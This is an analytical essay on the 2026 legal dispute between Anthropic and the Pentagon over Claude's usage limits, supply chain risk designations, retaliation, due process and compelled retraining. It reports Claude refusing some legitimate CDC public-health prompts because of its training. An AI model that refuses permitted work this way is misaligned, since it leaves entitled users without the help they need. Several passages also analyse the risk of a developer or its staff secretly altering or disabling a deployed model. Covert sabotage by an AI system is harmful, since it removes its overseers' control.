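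Whatever the statute means, the majority's view makes some practical sense, because a supplier's openness helps planners only if it comes early enough to act on. A supplier that announces it is switching off a radio network and does so a minute later has been completely open, but the soldiers are still left without radios.

This is why withdrawing service during use has effects similar to sabotage, even though it is usually done openly. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, and Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, reportedly did something similar to Ukrainian forces in 2022. A supplier that gives notice and keeps providing service during the transition is instead declining future business. In its February statement, for example, Anthropic promised that if the Pentagon dropped the company, its models would remain available on the proposed terms "for as long as required"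 while the military moved to another provider.

Secret sabotage is worse, because officials may go on relying on a product that no longer does what they think it does. Anthropic argued in its appeal brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly and then corrupted the model. That is a fair point about a saboteur who plans ahead, but it applies less to someone who argues openly, loses and then cheats. Officers who deliberately delay carrying out a policy, for example, have often argued against it first.

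The government's case depended on a prediction of this kind. In a March court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, its lawyers wrote that the President and Hegseth were worried about Anthropic's "potential future conduct", not its speech. The government used the company's open acts as evidence for its fear that the company would act secretly or suddenly. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates to the model.

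Lin found no explanation of why the Pentagon inferred from a company's open insistence on its terms that it would sabotage its own product. Disagreement can give a supplier a motive for sabotage, which is a reason to test the product carefully. But disagreement alone is poor evidence of sabotage, because contractors often argue with their customers.

### The refusals at the CDC

Nobody disputes that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, or that Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved" in one of the emails that Amodei and Michael exchanged between December 2025 and March 2026.

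The disagreement is over what to conclude about Anthropic from the refusals. Government lawyers brought them up repeatedly in Lin's court and gave them as one reason for losing trust in the company. The D.C. Circuit majority also relied on such refusals. Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

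Here a model declined tasks because of its training. This could have happened without any ill will, since a public-health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous germs, and a developer has good reason to make a model for the general public careful with such questions. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic looked at the CDC's work and decided to stop it, though the effect on the user would have been much the same if someone had.

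Refusals that come from a model's training are harder to plan around than a contract clause. A clause lists forbidden uses, while training gives the model tendencies that may lead it to refuse one request and accept a very similar one. Amodei has described Anthropic's approach as training on "high-level principles and values", a phrase the D.C. Circuit quoted. Nobody can use such principles to list in advance the prompts that will fail. Testers can find many of the failures by trying realistic tasks, as the Pentagon does, but they have to start again with each new version. According to Bot Mutiny, the court's majority remarked that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

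### The questioned operation

Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. He did not name any step Anthropic took to stop that use, and nobody disputes Amodei's later assurance that the company had no objection.

The executive's meaning is disputed. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny adds that, awkwardly for the company, Anthropic itself put into the court record press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid on Nicolás Maduro.

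The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the dispute over whether the two bans covered the operation. Awkwardly for the government, Michael had written in his memo that the existing terms of service "clearly permitted" the use. If he was right, the Pentagon doubted whether Anthropic would respect its rights under the contract, not what those rights were.

On the available evidence, the executive only questioned a use, which is voice in Hirschman's sense. A supplier with a usage policy will sometimes have to ask such questions, particularly if it cannot see what its customer is doing. The Maduro raid was over within hours, so a question asked afterwards could not have delayed it, although the majority called the operation "ongoing". The question could still worry a commander about the next operation, especially when it arrived second-hand through another contractor. A direct question to a named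 Pentagon official, with Anthropic's reading of the contract attached, would have done less damage.

### Exceptions by telephone

In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of claiming an approval role in the "operational decision chain". In a declaration on 24 March, he cited as the basis the disputed exchange of 4 December about calling the company in real time for exceptions to the bans.

Both sides agree that they were negotiating over the bans and that Anthropic wanted to keep them. They disagree about whether Anthropic asked for anything more. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had proposed contract language giving up any operational veto. The proposed clause is good evidence of Anthropic's eventual position, but not of what anyone said in a meeting on 4 December.

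If Michael's account is accurate, the proposal was a condition of sale with a procedure for exceptions, and whether it gave Anthropic a veto depends partly on what it is compared with. The terms already in force banned both uses outright, so a telephone line would have given the Pentagon a chance to get permission for uses it had agreed not to make. Michael compared the proposal with everything the law allowed, and by that standard a lawful operation would have had to wait for a company to approve it by telephone.

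Michael has the stronger argument about the exceptions. A commander who relies on getting an exception depends on Anthropic's answer, whatever the contract said before. But Anthropic's power would have covered only the two banned uses, and it would have existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what Claude was doing on the Pentagon's systems nor switch it off, so a commander who was refused an exception could have broken the contract and gone ahead. Officials would still have had to choose between a breach and a failed operation.

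### When employees disagree

A company's staff may object to what the state is doing even when the company does not, or may object to the company's willingness to help. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen employees resigned.

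Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, but said it would keep working with the military in other fields. Staff had protested (voice) and a few had resigned (exit), but the company made the decision to leave. The Pentagon had months of notice and found other contractors, including Palantir. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, which shows how little a staff protest binds a company in the long run.

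Employees can also refuse particular work. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine Google engineers had declined to build a security feature the company needed to compete for sensitive military contracts, and that managers had postponed the feature. The refusal may have left the Pentagon with one fewer bidder for a while, but it did not degrade any system already in use.

During the 2026 dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", which separated their views from those of their companies. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could be catastrophically misused. Signing a brief is about the most open way to object, and it doesn't change the product.

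OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of the break with Anthropic. Changing suppliers did not free the Pentagon from people who disagreed with it. An "any lawful use" clause binds the company that signs it, but the engineers who train the model may hold much the same views as Anthropic's.

Punishing open dissent would probably make dissenting employees harder to identify without changing their minds. Hirschman saw a related problem among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. The state has more to gain from a company that hears and answers its employees' objections. It also needs the company to prevent any employee from changing a model alone.

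### Which acts amount to an operational veto

A supplier holds an operational veto when someone there can make a decision about a particular operation that takes effect while the government still needs the product for it. A supplier has this power if it can withdraw service during use, or if officials must get its permission in real time, at least for the uses that requirement covers. Secret sabotage gives a supplier the same power but is more dangerous, because officials may not find out that anyone has overruled them.

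Public criticism does not give a supplier a veto over how the state uses its product. Neither does refusing to sell or selling on conditions, as long as the state has time to find a replacement. A supplier that questions a use can veto it only if it can threaten to cut off the service, and Anthropic had no way to do that.

A model's trained refusals are the hardest to classify. They can stop a task at a bad moment, but usually nobody has made a decision about that particular operation. They become a veto if the developer trains the model to obstruct an operation the developer knows about, or lifts refusals request by request depending on whether it approves. Otherwise they are closer to a fault or a known limitation, which the customer can test for and ask the developer to fix.

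The government can reply that a supplier can cause trouble without holding a veto. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical model keeps control over some lawful uses. This is a better complaint than Hegseth's charge that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto, and the CDC's experience gives it some support. But the Pentagon can reduce uncertainty with clearer terms, more testing and a second supplier, and it can decline to buy a model that remains too unpredictable. Hegseth's charge needs evidence of more than uncertainty, and most of the available evidence comes from Michael's account of the telephone calls.

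## What the government may do to a supplier that refuses

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government used or threatened almost every measure it has against a supplier that will not accept its terms. American law gives officials wide freedom to stop buying from a company, but much less to damage its business with other customers. No court has decided whether officials could make a developer retrain a model.

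### Buying elsewhere

The classic statement of the government's freedom as a buyer is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). Steel companies had challenged the minimum wages that the Secretary of Labor set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms.

Congress has since narrowed this freedom. Agencies must hold open competitions for most purchases, and a losing bidder can challenge the result. But an agency still decides what it needs, and the Pentagon may decide that it needs a model without usage limits.

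The government can also end most federal contracts early under a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets it stop the work whenever that suits its interests. It pays for the work already done and the cost of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A supplier can argue that officials acted in bad faith, but it will seldom win.

The main constitutional limit on both choices is freedom of speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas. After he criticised the county's commissioners in the local press, they ended his contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing existing work as punishment for what they say, even if they had no right to keep the work. It left open whether bidders with no existing contract have the same protection.

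When a contractor claims that the government punished it for speaking out, courts apply the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about the board's spending. They weigh the contractor's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in getting its work done. Officials can also win by proving that they would have made the same decision if the contractor had said nothing.

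At the July hearing, which Parloff (2026) live-blogged, Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Under *Umbehr*, the answer should clearly have been no.

### Debarment

Debarment is a formal finding that a company is not responsible enough to hold federal contracts. One agency's decision normally binds the whole executive branch, usually for up to three years. Typical grounds are fraud, bribery, antitrust offences and serious failures on earlier contracts. Under the federal purchasing rules, agencies may debar a company to protect the government but not to punish it.

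Under the ordinary debarment procedure, the company gets notice of the reasons and 30 days to answer. If it disputes important facts, it can usually have a hearing, with a lawyer and witnesses. But it cannot win new contracts once it has been given notice of proposed debarment, so even this procedure lets the government exclude a company before hearing its side.

The Pentagon never began debarment proceedings against Anthropic, and it would have had trouble finding grounds, because declining a contract term is not misconduct. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, and three other associations argued to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had in effect debarred the company without the required process.

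Government lawyers told Lin that ordinary purchasing powers would not have stopped Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. She responded by citing a rule that stops contractors from giving a debarred company most subcontracts above $45,000. This only partly answers the lawyers, because the Pentagon probably could not have debarred Anthropic. The Pentagon could more simply have specified in its contracts which models a prime contractor may use in the work it delivers.

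### A ban across the government

President Trump's order of 27 February applied to every federal agency, including those with no role in national security. In her March ruling, quoted in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and on 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. By the end of the next week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems.

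The government later called all this "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. She held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had broken a statute that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. She ruled for five other agencies on that claim, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps.

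Anthropic lost its broadest argument, that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President power to issue the order. Lin found that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She ruled against the ban because of the motive behind it and because Anthropic had no warning, so a president who had a better reason and heard from the maker first might be able to order all agencies to drop a product.

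The 2018 act that contains Section 4713 also lets a council of agencies recommend excluding a supplier after giving it notice and a chance to respond. The heads of homeland security, defence and national intelligence can then issue orders for their parts of the government. Trump's order did not go through that council.

### Cutting off a company's other customers

Hegseth went further than the President by banning military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban meant a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude to run its payroll.

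Government lawyers conceded to Lin that no statute authorised the order. They asked her to assume that Hegseth had therefore not meant it literally, but they would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin thought contractors had good reason to take the order literally. The Pentagon has broad freedom to choose its suppliers, so it could have enforced the ban quietly by giving no more work to companies that ignored it.

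The order caused alarm before Lin suspended it on 26 March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The injunction prevented anyone from testing the company's forecasts.

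The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce others into punishing it for its speech.

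The Pentagon has similar leverage over companies that depend on its contracts. Lin cited *Vullo* for the slightly different point that the First Amendment still applies when officials act against a speaker's business relationships instead of its words. *Vullo* would not help a company that officials had targeted for some reason other than speech. But Hegseth's ban was unlawful regardless of his motive, because he had no authority to impose it.

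Congress can authorise a ban of this sort. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, even in work unrelated to the government. A federal court in Texas upheld that law in 2020. Huawei's American customers therefore faced much the same choice that Hegseth gave Anthropic's customers, except that elected representatives had voted to impose it.

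### Why the two courts disagreed about speech

Lin and the appeals court majority agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about the cause and about the process the company should have received.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The President's ban, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 exclusion |
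| Proof of cause | Anthropic had to show that speech was a substantial motive; the government then had to show it would have acted anyway | Anthropic had to prove that speech caused the exclusion |
| Cause found | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Process required | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards were enough |

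Judge Katsas, whose reasoning appears at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied mainly on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay argued for limits on AI-powered weapons. It acted only when the talks broke down. Katsas called some of Hegseth's language "pungent" but wrote that such rhetoric is seldom a good guide to whether the government has acted lawfully. He read the post as mainly a complaint about access to Claude.

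Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The usage limits were not new either, and they had caused no alarm in two years. She found no mention of Anthropic as untrustworthy or a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Then Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and the President called it "woke". Both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Since the private talks had been polite, Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure. She also thought that announcing the penalties on social media before anyone had done the paperwork made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

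The timing does not show whether the penalties were for the refusal or the public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both and the penalties followed a day later. Katsas's history shows that criticism without a refusal had not led to penalties, but not that a refusal without criticism would have. Both may have been necessary, in which case the speech was still a cause.

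The best evidence for the majority is Hegseth's private ultimatum of 24 February. He threatened to keep Anthropic from working with other agencies or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon if it refused the contract term, and he carried out the threat when it did. The ultimatum also weakens one of Lin's arguments. In a later court filing, the Pentagon worried about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Lin read this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic, but on 24 February accepting them would apparently have been enough.

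The best evidence for Lin's view is Under Secretary Michael's memo on the risk from Anthropic, in which he counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" towards that risk. Insults in a post may be bluster, but a memo is meant to give the official reasons, so it is hard to argue that the company's public statements played no part in the decision.

Barring an arts agency from using Claude does nothing for military security, so Lin was right to see a punishment. But the breadth of the penalties doesn't show that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them, because they could have imposed the same penalties for refusing a deal. Hegseth had threatened broad exclusion over the contract term before Amodei's final statement. Punishing a company for refusing a deal can still be illegal if officials lack the authority or don't follow a fair process, even if it isn't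 retaliation for speech.

The burden of proof matters because the evidence is mixed. Once Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, any doubt about what the Pentagon would otherwise have done counted against the government. The majority put the burden on Anthropic, but also saw "no causal connection" between its speech and the exclusion, so on its reading of the evidence, the company would have lost under either test.

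The split also arose partly because the judges were reviewing different measures. The majority had to explain only a ban on Claude in the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a dispute over terms explains that fairly well. Lin had to explain much more, and she thought the government was using its power to regulate. She therefore declined to apply the *Pickering* balance, which gives officials extra leeway when they act as employers or customers. She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too, since the measures went far beyond any sensible response to the supposed risk.

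But the two rulings do conflict on retaliation. Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the Section 4713 designation, after the same dispute. The judges mostly drew different inferences from the same events, and differences in the evidence are unlikely to explain the conflict. Lin did look beyond the Pentagon's official file, for instance at Michael's email of 4 March saying that a deal was very close, but she wrote that she did not need that email to reach her conclusion.

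Other facts about the case do not help to choose between them. At the May hearing, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". That is true of every developer's models, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Judge Henderson's votes do not settle the choice either. She joined the April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which called the contract refusal the "impetus" for the designation, but in September she dissented on the statute and did not reach the speech question.

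The available evidence better supports the majority's explanation for the exclusion from Pentagon work. Hegseth would probably have removed a supplier that quietly refused the same term. But he might have used milder measures, and Lin's finding that criticism made the wider penalties worse is plausible. Her conclusion that no reasonable factfinder could side with the government is harder to defend now that two appeals judges have done so on a closely related question.

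### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Nobody has a property right in future government contracts. But courts protect a company's reputation when the government both damages that reputation and takes away a legal right, a rule known as "stigma-plus". In a 1971 case from Wisconsin, a town had posted a woman's name as an excessive drinker, which also made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the town should have given her notice and a hearing first.

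Lin found that the government had treated Anthropic similarly by labeling the company an adversary and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Lin then considered whether the government could act before holding a hearing, which depends on what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how urgently the government needs to act.

Lin thought a mistake was likely because Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation. The company could have corrected this at once if anyone had shown it the memo. She also saw no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and could have kept the next version out while it heard from Anthropic. Secrecy was not a reason to decide without hearing from Anthropic either, since the government later filed its whole record on a public docket.

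The D.C. Circuit majority thought a later hearing was enough. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but lets an agency head delay both for "an urgent national security interest". Hegseth used that exception. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given the company a fair opportunity to object.

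That opportunity led to a second decision. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic then challenged the new decision too. By then the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts and begun removing Claude, and Hegseth had publicly called his original decision "final". He could still have changed his mind, but a hearing before the original decision would have given Anthropic a better chance to persuade him.

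The majority's ruling is hard to reconcile with a recent decision of its own court. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, without a particular need for haste, the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice, disclosed the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. Lin relied on the decision nine days later.

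Two differences may matter: Congress wrote an exception for urgent cases into Section 4713, and Anthropic was excluded during a war. But a statute cannot excuse a breach of the Constitution. The Pentagon also meant to keep using Anthropic's model for up to six months, so the war does not explain why it could not take a few days to hear from the company.

Winning on due process alone might not have gained Anthropic much, because a company that wins the right to a hearing may still lose at that hearing. Hesai stayed on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation altogether, but only because she also found that it broke the statute.

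### The case for a rehearing

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the four main arguments in Anthropic's petition of 13 October. The first is that the majority's reading of the statute gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility or bad motive.

The company's second argument is that Hegseth invoked urgency in one unexplained sentence, and that the majority wrongly excused this as a harmless error. Third, the company says it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". Under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, those organizations are entitled to notice and a chance to respond before designation unless the government shows a particular need. Fourth, the company argues that the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in the Pentagon's own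 words.

The argument about terrorist organisations is probably the strongest reason for the full court to rehear the case, because full courts exist partly to keep their panels' rulings consistent. The argument about retaliation is weaker at this stage because it depends on the judges reading the evidence differently, and full courts seldom rehear a case for that reason alone.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's petition, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Whether it does depends on what counts as punishment. A supplier that refuses a contract's terms ordinarily loses that contract,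 but the majority's ruling also lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of work that other companies do for it.

### Forcing a company to supply

On 24 February Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, and must renew most of its powers every few years. The Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and require the company to accept those orders if it can fill them. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year.

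The Pentagon routinely uses the first of these powers, for example to get weapons parts ahead of civilian customers. In those cases the seller is usually willing, and the two sides disagree only about whose order comes first. Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic was over two uses of its AI that the company objected to. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon and was not trying to serve other customers first.

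The text supports arguments on both sides. The power to require acceptance exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress was concerned with the order of deliveries, not with what a customer may do with a product. The power to allocate services is less restricted, because the President may use it "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Government lawyers would probably have relied on those words.

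The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders would have helped Anthropic. They normally let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the supplier does not supply the item. The two bans had been in Anthropic's government terms from the start, so they look like established terms. The government could reply that Anthropic negotiated its usage policy customer by customer. Commerce can also direct a supplier to accept an order that the rules would otherwise let it reject.

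No court had to decide any of this, because the government never issued an order. An order for the existing Claude Gov model without the two contractual bans would have been the easiest for the government to defend. Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with that model, so the order would mainly have removed the company's right to complain of a breach.

The Steel Seizure case, which President Truman lost in 1952, suggests how courts would treat an order that went beyond the Defense Production Act. The Act was already law when Truman seized the steel mills, and it then included a power to take property. Truman did not use that power, and his lawyers told the Supreme Court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let the power lapse the following year.

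A president who wanted to force Anthropic to supply Claude would therefore need to show that the Act covers the order. If it did, he would have the authority from Congress that Truman lacked. If it did not, the case suggests that he could not rely on his powers as commander-in-chief instead, since Truman lost during a war, over steel that the army needed for its weapons.

### Retraining a model under orders

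Without the contractual bans, Claude would still have refused some tasks because of its training. The government might have wanted a version trained to accept those tasks, but an order to make one would have a weaker legal basis, because a model that Anthropic has never made is not an item it supplies.

The government has a partial precedent. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which it had never made. But the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so the order did not test whether the Act can make an unwilling company develop a new product.

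Forced retraining would also raise a question about speech. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) argues that Anthropic's refusal to sign was principled but was not speech. Forcing a company to create custom expression is different. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she opposed. Anthropic might make a similar claim, because a language model is built partly out of expression, including the constitution the company wrote for Claude. The article leaves open whether that claim would succeed.

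The government could answer that it wanted a working tool and was not asking Anthropic to express a view. Nobody in the Pentagon would mistake an intelligence summary for Anthropic's opinion. This reply would work well against an objection about target recognition, but less well if officials ordered Anthropic to rewrite the principles Claude uses to weigh privacy or political freedom.

Apple raised a related objection in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring the company to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, which left the argument undecided.

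Even if the courts upheld an order to retrain a model, the result might not be useful. The government can give orders to a company, but the company's engineers can resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would make it very hard to force them to stay. Those who stayed would be changing a military system against their wishes. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic's staff would make hidden changes, the order would give them both an opportunity and a motive to do so.

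### Can a company be both essential and a threat?

Lin thought Hegseth's threats to compel the company and to designate it contradicted each other. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they were still pursuing a contract with the company the day after designating it and later discussed how to work with it on Mythos.

A supplier can logically be both essential and dangerous to depend on. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States kept buying Russian engines for the rockets that launched its military satellites because it had no quick replacement. Depending on the engines was more dangerous because they were essential. Congress limited the purchases and set a date for ending them.

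The same reasoning can explain the six-month phase-out of Claude. If the Pentagon could not replace the model at once, it had to keep using it for a time, whatever it thought of Anthropic. The same reasoning might also explain the interest in Mythos, if officials thought a strong cyber defence tool was worth some risk.

Fear of sabotage does not explain the choice that Hegseth offered on 24 February. The United States did not tell the Russian engine maker that signing a new contract would stop it being a risk. Anthropic could apparently have avoided designation by accepting the words "all lawful uses", though its staff, models and ability to change them before delivery would have stayed the same. Someone who feared sabotage would have wanted more testing or a different supplier, because a signed promise from a suspected saboteur would not have made them feel much safer.

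The offer makes more sense if Hegseth's real concern was that a supplier might refuse permission at a bad moment. Signing the clause or, in principle, an order under the Defense Production Act would have addressed that concern. This reading fits the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract. It also makes the two threats less contradictory than Lin believed, because both were ways to get the same permission. But it leaves little support for the claim that Anthropic might secretly damage its own model, which the government needed to show in Lin's court.

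## What counts as a supply chain risk in law

Michael argued in his memo of 2 March, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, that Anthropic's usage limits were a supply chain risk. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition" in Section 3252. Judge Lin disagreed. A month later, two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit accepted much the same reasoning, but under Section 4713, which Congress had worded differently.

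### The two definitions

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The tampering can happen at any stage from design to maintenance, and it must serve to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system. The Pentagon repeats this wording in *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), a standard notice to companies bidding for its contracts.

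Section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit quoted, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data ..." a covered product. The tampering must serve to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the power | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
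| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Which acts count | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or otherwise to "subvert" | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise to "manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces or weapons | Most information technology, including cloud services and telecommunications equipment |
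| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consulting procurement officials; explaining the decision to Congress | A joint recommendation from two senior officials; notice to the supplier, which can wait in urgent cases; explaining the decision to Congress |

Section 4713 also normally requires an agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer to advise that the risk is "significant" before the agency head can act, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

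Under any reading of either definition, an honest supplier with poor security can pose a supply chain risk. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network software several federal agencies used. SolarWinds was a victim, but its product gave an adversary a way into government systems. Because both statutes concern risk, officials can also act before anyone has tampered with anything.

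The statutes differ in how far an exclusion reaches. Suppose a shipyard uses Claude to write control software for a submarine's weapons and also to draft its staff newsletter. Section 3252 could cover the software, but the Pentagon's regulations leave out equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Lin noted that nothing in Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of other agencies, or make contractors drop it if their work involves no covered systems. Just Security describes the power as a "tailored national security authority" for protecting the most sensitive military systems. Section 4713 goes further by letting an agency bar the supplier from subcontracts for any of the agency's work, though the shipyard could probably still use Claude for its newsletter.

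### What worried Congress

In 2010, when Congress was writing what became Section 3252, a Senate report warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon vulnerable to suppliers of parts and software who might introduce "counterfeit or malicious code". Pentagon instructions issued two years later named the likely culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin thought this explained why the statute gives the supplier no hearing, since most adversaries would be foreigners without due process rights.

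In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, for fear that Russian intelligence could use it to get into federal computers. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. Congress then banned Kaspersky's products by name, and restricted Huawei's in August 2018. The act containing Section 4713 followed that December and gave agencies a standing power, so that Congress would not have to legislate against one company at a time.

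The order of these laws helps the government. The August law also made the Pentagon's older power permanent and kept the words "adversary" and "subvert". Four months later, the same Congress used "any person" and "manipulate" in another law. Courts usually presume that legislators who choose different words mean different things.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the legislative history points to a different kind of threat. Frazier grants that such history cannot settle a case. It is weaker evidence than the text, because laws often reach beyond the problem that prompted them. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court applied a 1964 ban on sex discrimination to the harassment of a male oil-rig worker by other men, which was hardly what Congress had in mind. So Congress's fear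 of Russia and China does not by itself exempt an American company.

### Covert acts or any control over the product

Lin read Section 3252 as "directed at covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could secretly add unwanted functions in an update, and that Anthropic differed only because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If such conduct made a company a potential adversary, the Secretary could exclude any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust, and the statute's limits would have no effect. In her March 2026 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she had called it an "Orwellian notion" to treat a company as a potential adversary for this.

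The D.C. Circuit majority relied on different words, "manipulate" and "deny". CCIA reports that it took the first to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and the second to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Anthropic meets both definitions because it controls how Claude works by training restrictions into it, and those restrictions make Claude decline some tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, so the two courts do not disagree about what either statute means.

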